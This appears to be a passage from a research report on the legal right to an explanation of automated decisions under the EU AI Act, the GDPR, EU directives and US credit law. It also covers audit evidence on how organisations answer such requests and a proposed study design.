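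A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that her bank's system is on it. Her argument is the weaker one, because the article requires the system to be high-risk as well as listed. But the Commission's view does not bind the courts. The two Austrian publications give August 2026 as the starting date, but both appeared before the amendment and do not address the question.

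Even if a court sided with the applicant, she might not know that there was a decision to ask about. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, which would remove the first obstacle Edwards and Veale identified, but this duty is in the postponed part of the act. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center interprets the duty as also requiring deployers to mention the right to an explanation, though the wording does not expressly say so.

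### Older systems may escape for longer

The December 2027 date may not matter for many people, because under the amended Article 111 the act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. On that wording, a bank could buy a scoring system in November 2027, keep its design unchanged, and never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86.

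A recital on EUR-Lex widens the exemption by letting a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline keep selling the same type and model afterwards. The recital mostly concerns providers' duties, so a court might confine the exemption to those duties and still let people use Article 86. It may also be hard to tell when retraining a model on new data becomes a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but systems used by private lenders and employers have none.

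The GDPR has no such exemption for older software. Until at least December 2027, most people in the EU will therefore have to rely on the right the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* or on a sector-specific law.

### Borrowers and platform workers have more specific rights

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data. As Górski describes it, a lender has to give the consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also ask for a human to review the result. When the lender refuses an application, it has to tell the consumer that it used automated processing and explain how to contest the decision.

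Lawyers disagree about whether a borrower can also use Article 86, because that article applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. Wendehorst and Dorffner use a credit check as their main example of how Article 86 would work. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center considers the overlap with the GDPR unresolved and advises companies to assume that Article 86 applies when in doubt.

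The words "to the extent" suggest a middle position, in which Article 86 adds only what the other law leaves out. The dispute wouldn't matter if a lender answered under every law at once, but a reluctant lender could use it to tell an applicant that she had cited the wrong law.

The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who work through apps such as Uber. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid it by saying that an employee approved the result. Workers can ask for an explanation of any such decision and discuss it with a contact person.

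Workers do not have to ask for an explanation of the most serious decisions. A platform that suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam spent years obtaining an order for this kind of information.

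### The United States starts from the refusal

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The duty is the same whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision. An applicant therefore does not have to know about the software, cite an article of law or prove that the decision was automated to get the reasons.

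Regulation B also bars a lender from saying only that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, a requirement few explanation laws state so directly.

The notices can still be brief. The regulation's sample form is a checklist with entries such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The applicant learns which parts of her application mattered, which is more than most of the European insurers told their customers, but she does not learn, for example, how much income would have been enough.

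In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance stating that lenders could not use a complex model as an excuse for giving vague reasons or none. The guidance interpreted duties already in the statute and the regulation, so those duties apply with or without it.

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision technology cover important decisions in areas such as housing, education, jobs and healthcare, as well as loans. Businesses must notify people before using the technology and, on request, explain its logic and how they used its output in the person's case. Businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

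However, the rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if an employee understands the output, considers it along with other information and has the authority to decide differently. This requires more than signing a form, but the applicant still cannot check whether the employee did it. Businesses may also withhold trade secrets.

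The table matches the known causes of failure with the laws that address them.

| Cause of failure | Laws that address it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The person does not know a system was used | AI Act, Consumer Credit Directive, Platform Work Directive, California's rules | The AI Act's duty to notify starts in December 2027 |
| The organisation denies that the decision was automated | Article 86, both directives, US credit notices | Under Article 86, a deployer can say the output had little influence |
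| Secrecy | GDPR, through the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Article 86 has no procedure of its own, and California exempts trade secrets |
| Generic text | US credit notices, Platform Work Directive, and to some extent Article 86 | A short list of reasons can be enough |
| No check on truth | US credit notices must give the lender's actual reasons | The applicant cannot verify them |
| No sanction | Platform Work Directive, US credit law, and partly the AI Act | Article 86 is missing from the AI Act's main list of fines |

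*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares Article 86 with the GDPR on secrecy. Under the GDPR, an authority or court weighs the company's secret against the person's interest. According to the Austrian manual, companies will probably be able to withhold some information under Article 86 too, but not all of it. Without a similar procedure under Article 86, the company first decides what to withhold, and the person has to find someone to challenge that decision.

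### Honest explanations can still mislead

None of the European laws specifies a method for explaining a complex model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows why this matters even when the organisation is honest. One of its examples is SHAP, a popular method that splits a model's prediction into a contribution from each factor:

Prediction = average prediction + contribution of factor 1 + contribution of factor 2 + …

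Suppose a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease in a 43-year-old patient. SHAP gives the patient's age a contribution of −0.22, which lowers the predicted risk. A chart of similar patients shows that this contribution rises with age, so the doctor concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted risk falls instead. Changing the age can also change the contributions of other factors, such as chest pain during exercise, and the chart for age does not show those changes.

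The problem arises when the effect of one factor depends on another, which is common in complex models, but not when the model adds up a separate effect for each factor, as the invented lender's scorecard did.

Counterfactuals, which the CJEU thought might be a sufficient explanation, have a similar weakness. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her with €5,000 in savings, but if that approval held only for a narrow range of values, the model could refuse her again once she has saved €6,000. The paper proves that a counterfactual reveals nothing reliable about the model unless it holds for some range of values around either the applicant's current details or the suggested ones.

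It proposes an "explanation card" that gives this range. In its loan example, the card states that the advice to the applicant remains valid as long as she increases her savings enough and does not open a checking account. The provider could supply such cards to the deployer, which could use them to answer requests under Article 86.

A card would help an honest bank avoid giving useless advice, but applicants could not use it to detect a dishonest bank, because they would have to trust the stated range as well.

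### What happens to a deployer that refuses

The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of certain listed provisions, but Article 86 is not among them. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center concludes that breaching Article 86 carries no direct sanction. Wendehorst and Dorffner disagree, because another paragraph requires member states to provide effective penalties for infringements of the act in general.

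The 2026 amendment strengthens their argument, because that paragraph now refers to "any infringement" and expressly mentions administrative fines. Each country still sets the size of the penalty for ignoring an explanation request, and some may choose a small one. A deployer that also fails to tell people it uses a high-risk system faces the larger fines, because the duty to notify is on the list.

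The rules are stricter for systems supervised by the Commission's AI Office, including those built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group. The amendment lets the office fine operators for breaching any applicable provision, even one missing from the list, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until they comply. For a company with Uber's 2025 turnover, the maximum would be about €6 million a day, compared with the €4,000 a day set by the Amsterdam court. Most banks and employers that use specialised scoring software would deal with a national authority instead, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that several countries had yet to appoint theirs.

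Compensation is unlikely to make up for weak penalties. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that under Austrian law, a rejected borrower seeking to recover further losses would have to prove that the bank broke Article 86, that the breach stopped her from challenging the refusal effectively, and that the challenge would have succeeded. To prove the last point, she may need the explanation the bank withheld. They recommend that Austria allow broader compensation for non-financial harm.

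Austria's free or inexpensive consumer conciliation services would not help her either. They generally handle disputes under an existing contract, and she has none because the bank turned her down. Group action is more promising because approved organisations can enforce the AI Act through collective lawsuits. An approved consumer association could therefore sue a bank that sends everyone the same inadequate letter.

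By comparison, the Platform Work Directive lets data protection authorities impose GDPR-level fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. In the United States, a credit applicant can sue the lender directly and claim punitive damages of up to $10,000.

### A proposal to narrow access requests

These laws add new rights, but the Commission has proposed to narrow the GDPR right of access, the older right that people can use now. Controllers can already refuse an access request, or charge for it, if it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would let them do the same when people abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It would also make refusals easier to defend, because a controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive.

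The Commission's example of abuse is someone who provokes a company into refusing a request so that they can demand compensation. Employers also object when staff use access requests to gather evidence for lawsuits, but existing case law supports noyb's view that this is legitimate. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient was entitled to a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist.

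The effect on explanation requests is harder to predict. A person who asks why a bank refused her a loan usually wants the loan, and the bank might call that a purpose other than protecting her data. She has a good answer, because the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest such decisions. Someone who wants the same information for a discrimination or pay claim would be in a weaker position.

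The change is not yet law. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on the data protection and privacy package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text before the GDPR changes.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the right to an explanation does not depend on why the person asks, and the proposal would not change that. But Article 86 also has no rules on excessive requests, and the Austrian manual advises companies to borrow the GDPR's. If the EU widens the GDPR's definition of an excessive request, companies could use the wider definition to refuse explanations under the AI Act too.

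## How far do findings on access requests carry over to explanations?

Audits of access requests are a fairly good guide to whether organisations will answer explanation requests, but a poor guide to what the answers will contain. The same employees often handle both, so a request sent to a mailbox nobody reads would fail either way. But explaining a decision is a different task from copying stored data, and usually harder.

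Statisticians call this a problem of external validity. *External Validity* (2015), a paper on the mathematics of such inferences, cites a 1963 definition of the term as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements a finding applies to. All four differ between the audits and a forecast for Article 86. In most audits, auditors requested data from websites, apps and data brokers, often before the recent court rulings, and counted the replies. A forecast for Article 86 is about how well lenders and employers will answer requests for reasons under a newer law.

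### What the two tasks share

Under the GDPR, requests for data access and requests for explanations both rest on Article 15, have the same one-month deadline and fall under the same regulators. Answering either kind earns the organisation no money, and people who get a poor answer rarely complain.

Requests for explanations can fail in the same ways as access requests. According to the European Data Protection Board's *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025), a review of 1,185 controllers, a small organisation may leave all access requests to one employee, who may be ill or on holiday. Some organisations don't recognise a request that doesn't mention the GDPR or that arrives through an unexpected channel.

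Experience carries over less well, because an organisation can be used to sending out data but have almost no practice in explaining what it does with them. About 74 percent of the controllers reported receiving no more than ten access requests in 2023. Forty-four percent said that none of their requests had specifically asked how they used the data, although some of these controllers may have received no requests at all.

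### Where the tasks differ

| Difference | Access request | Explanation request | Access audits are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work involved | Find the data and copy them | Work out how the system treated one case and describe it | Too hopeful |
| Automation | Many large services have download tools | None of the studies found a similar tool | Too hopeful |
| Legal duty | Owed to anyone whose data the organisation holds | Depends on the kind of decision | Too hopeful |
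| Scope | All the person's data, in every system | One decision | Too gloomy |
| Relationship | Sometimes none, as with data brokers | Usually a customer or applicant | Too gloomy |

The best evidence on the first difference comes from a survey by Custers and Heijne. All 12 regulators that answered said controllers provide the data they collected from the person, but only 3 of 10 said controllers describe how the algorithm works. With so few answers, the true shares could be from 76 to 100 percent for the data and from 11 to 60 percent for the description. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the figures are only regulators' impressions.

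Large platforms do better in access audits than they would if employees answered the requests, because they use automated download tools. Even with these tools, the responses are often poor, as noyb found with large technology companies. A company without a tool for explanations needs an employee to write each one, or at least a template.

The conditions on the legal duty also affect how auditors score a reply. An organisation normally breaks the law if it refuses to send any of the data it holds, but it may be acting legally if it refuses to explain a decision.

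An access request is harder to answer fully than a request for an explanation in one respect, because it covers more data. The EDPB found that some controllers search only their most commonly used databases or leave out back-ups and internal messages. A lender that omits an old email has sent an incomplete copy of the data, but it can still explain a refusal well. The rate of good explanations could therefore be higher than the low rates of complete replies found in access audits.

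A person who asks about a decision is also easier to identify than a stranger writing to a data broker, because the organisation has recently dealt with her. This may be one reason home insurers replied more often than the organisations in most access audits.

### Who asked, who answered and when

Most audits overstate how easily ordinary people could get an answer, because expert requesters are more persistent. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which requesters had to send at least one reminder in 56 percent of cases before they received anything other than an automatic reply. In 13 percent of cases, they had to send more than four. Most people who wanted an explanation for a rise in their insurance premium would not send that many.

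Organisations may also recognise that a requester is a researcher. This could make them more careful or more guarded, so the direction of the bias is unknown. Van Kempen and colleagues used a researcher's real name in their audit of access requests. For their later study of deletion and opt-out requests, they invented two people because a web search for the researchers' names would have hinted at the study's purpose.

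The volunteers in the five-country insurance study were mostly the researchers' colleagues and acquaintances, which matters only if companies treat some customers differently from others, as one German insurer did. The volunteers also had a letter that cited the correct article of the law, so their results were probably somewhat better than ordinary customers would get.

The two biases in noyb's sample, legal disputes and expert help, pull in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

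The favourable findings on compliance in the EDPB's review are probably too optimistic. The authorities contacted 13,893 controllers, and fewer than one in ten responded. Some authorities made the questionnaire compulsory, but where it was voluntary, controllers with no procedure for access requests had good reason to ignore it.

Most of the studies are too pessimistic because they are old. The insurers answered before the CJEU's 2023 ruling on credit scores and its 2025 ruling on explanations, and a company that denied any duty to explain in 2021 would find that harder today. But the 2025 ruling also raised the standard for a good answer. A list of pricing factors that was arguably lawful in 2021 would no longer be enough, so companies could improve their letters and still score lower in an audit.

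### What the small samples can show

Of the 26 home insurers, 24 replied, or 92 percent. A 95 percent interval shows how far chance alone could have moved that figure. The simplest formula gives a range of 82 to 103 percent, which is impossible, so a better choice for small samples is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.923), n is the number of insurers (26), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval is 0.869 ± 0.110, or about 76 to 98 percent.

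The interval accounts only for chance, and it is valid only if the insurers were a random sample of some larger group. The researchers instead picked large companies, which together held between 40 and 95 percent of each national market. We can therefore infer little from the interval about small insurers and nothing about banks or employers.

The study of 15 Norwegian companies, none of which explained its algorithms, needs a different calculation. If the true share of companies that explain is r, the chance that all 15 fail to do so is (1 − r)¹⁵. This falls to 5 percent when r is about 0.18:

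1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

Finding no explanations among 15 Norwegian companies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18 percent. This result also does not clearly conflict with the insurance study, in which 4 of 26 companies (15 percent) explained how some factors affected the price. If the Norwegian companies had the same rate, a sample of 15 would contain no explanation about 8 percent of the time.

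### Why rates from different studies do not multiply

The studies can't be combined into one forecast, because the insurers all had a customer to write about, while most of California's data brokers held nothing on the person who asked. In these studies, 57 percent of the brokers replied to access requests, and 2 of the 24 insurers that replied told the customer which of her own details they had used. Multiplying the two rates gives just under 5 percent, but that figure describes neither group.

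Multiplication works only if the second rate comes from the organisations that passed the first stage. Suppose that 100 companies receive an explanation request, and half of them have trained privacy staff:

| Companies | Reply | Explain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with trained staff | 45 | 27 |
| 50 without | 15 | 0 |
| All 100 | 60 | 27 |

An audit of all 100 companies would find that 60 percent reply. A separate study of companies with trained staff would find that 60 percent of replies contain an explanation (27 of 45). Multiplying the two gives an estimate that 36 percent of companies provide an explanation, but the true figure is 27 percent. The estimate is too high because the companies that reply least also explain least.

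Real studies differ in more ways than this. *Chronicling GDPR Transparency Rights in Practice* describes earlier audits as disparate and hard to compare. Even among California's brokers, the reply rate that van Kempen and colleagues found for access requests did not hold for deletion requests.

A safer method is to follow one sample through every stage. The 26 insurers are the only group large enough for this.

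| Stage | Insurers | Share of all 26 | 95% interval | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 24 | 92% | 76–98% | 92% |
| Named at least one pricing factor | 21 | 81% | 62–91% | 88% |
| Gave the customer's own details | 2 | 8% | 2–24% | 10% |
| Gave an explanation that proved true | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The number of insurers falls by far the most between those that named factors and those that applied them to the customer, a step that access audits do not measure. Higher response rates would make little difference. If the two insurers that did not reply had done so and behaved like the rest, the expected number giving the customer's own details would have risen from 2 to about 2.2.

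### Predictions for four kinds of organisation

These predictions assume that a person sends one clear request, cites the law and does not complain to a regulator.

At least three-quarters of large firms with standard products will reply, and most will name some of the factors they use. Fewer than a quarter will say how those factors applied to the person, unless the law requires specific reasons, as it does for credit refusals in the United States. Confidence in these predictions is high for home insurers, because the German study found a similar pattern, and moderate for banks and other insurers. The EDPB also found better procedures in large organisations and in regulated sectors such as finance. The main uncertainty is whether the 2025 ruling has already changed firms' standard letters.

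Between a third and a half of data brokers will not reply to requests for explanations, and most of the rest will say that they hold no data on the person or made no decision about them. Confidence in the non-reply estimate is moderate, because it rests on an audit of a whole state registry, but that audit tested access requests. Confidence in the prediction about replies is low, since no study has asked brokers for explanations. Credit agencies are less able to give either answer, because they hold data on most adults and the 2023 ruling makes it harder for them to say that only the bank decides.

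Many employers will answer requests for an explanation by saying that a person made the decision or that the law does not cover their software. New York employers mostly took that position, and so did several insurers. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, but there is no good basis for predicting how many employers will reply. Once Article 86 takes practical effect, more employers will probably argue that the software had little influence. Work platforms should do better when they close an account, because EU law now requires them to give written reasons without being asked.

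Results will vary more among public bodies than in the other groups, and confidence in any single figure is low. A few authorities in the EDPB's review counted government among the sectors that comply better, but another found public bodies worse than companies because they had fewer resources. Public bodies will probably find it harder to keep their general criteria secret. In India, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, courts and the information commission have ordered disclosure of computerised criteria under the Right to Information Act. The Act exempts information held in commercial confidence, which could matter when a private company supplied the software. Disclosing the criteria also does not tell an applicant how they were applied to her.

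### A study that could decide between the views

A better study would send explanation requests before and after a new right takes effect. Article 86 would suit this design because it will probably have no practical effect until December 2027. It covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not home insurance, so home insurers could serve as a comparison group. If personal explanations became 20 percentage points more common among life and health insurers and 5 points more common among home insurers, the new right would probably account for about 15 points of the increase among life and health insurers. Researchers would have to record each system's age, since Article 86 may not apply to software already on the market.

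To test whether explanations are true, the researchers would need to know some organisations' decision rules. A lender could deposit its scoring formula with an independent auditor without telling the employees who answer requests. Lenders that agree to this are probably more open than most, so the study should also include organisations that have made no such agreement.

Researchers could use paired applications for those. Requests for non-binding insurance quotes would work well because they avoid the legal risk of a false loan application.

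The people who score the replies should not know which organisation wrote them, when it did so, or whether anyone had complained. They should score separately whether a reply is specific to the person, whether she could use it to contest the decision, and whether it is true. Researchers should also test the recipients. If the formula is known, researchers can ask recipients to predict how a change in their details would affect the result, then check the answer.

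Finally, the researchers would randomly assign half of the people who received an inadequate reply to file a formal complaint with the data protection authority, and the other half to send an ordinary reminder on the same day. This would separate the effect of a complaint from the effect of writing again. Complaints can succeed, at least formally. In the Spanish credit card case that Custers and Heijne describe, the authority ordered the lender to give a complete answer.

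The study would have to be much larger than earlier ones. Suppose 10 percent of people obtain a good explanation after a reminder and 25 percent after a complaint. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms. If complaints raised the rate only to 15 percent, they would need almost 700 per group. They would also have to wait several years for the slower authorities.

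| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Few people get a good explanation in either half, and many complaints fail because the law does not cover the decision | The right will stay on paper |
| The complaint half gets far more explanations that are specific, usable and true | Enforcement is the missing part |
| Complaints produce longer and more specific replies, but recipients still cannot predict results or spot wrong decisions | A good explanation may not exist |
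| Most first replies are true and good enough for recipients to pass the test, and complaints add little | Most replies are reasonable |

The results could differ by type of system. If complaints led to true and usable explanations of simple scorecards but not of complex models, the second and third views would each be right about part of the market.

A poor result in the complaint half would be harder to interpret if the authorities had not acted, so researchers should record which complaints led to an order and what each person received afterwards. Those cases would not be a fair experiment, however, because authorities may act first on the complaints that are easiest to win.
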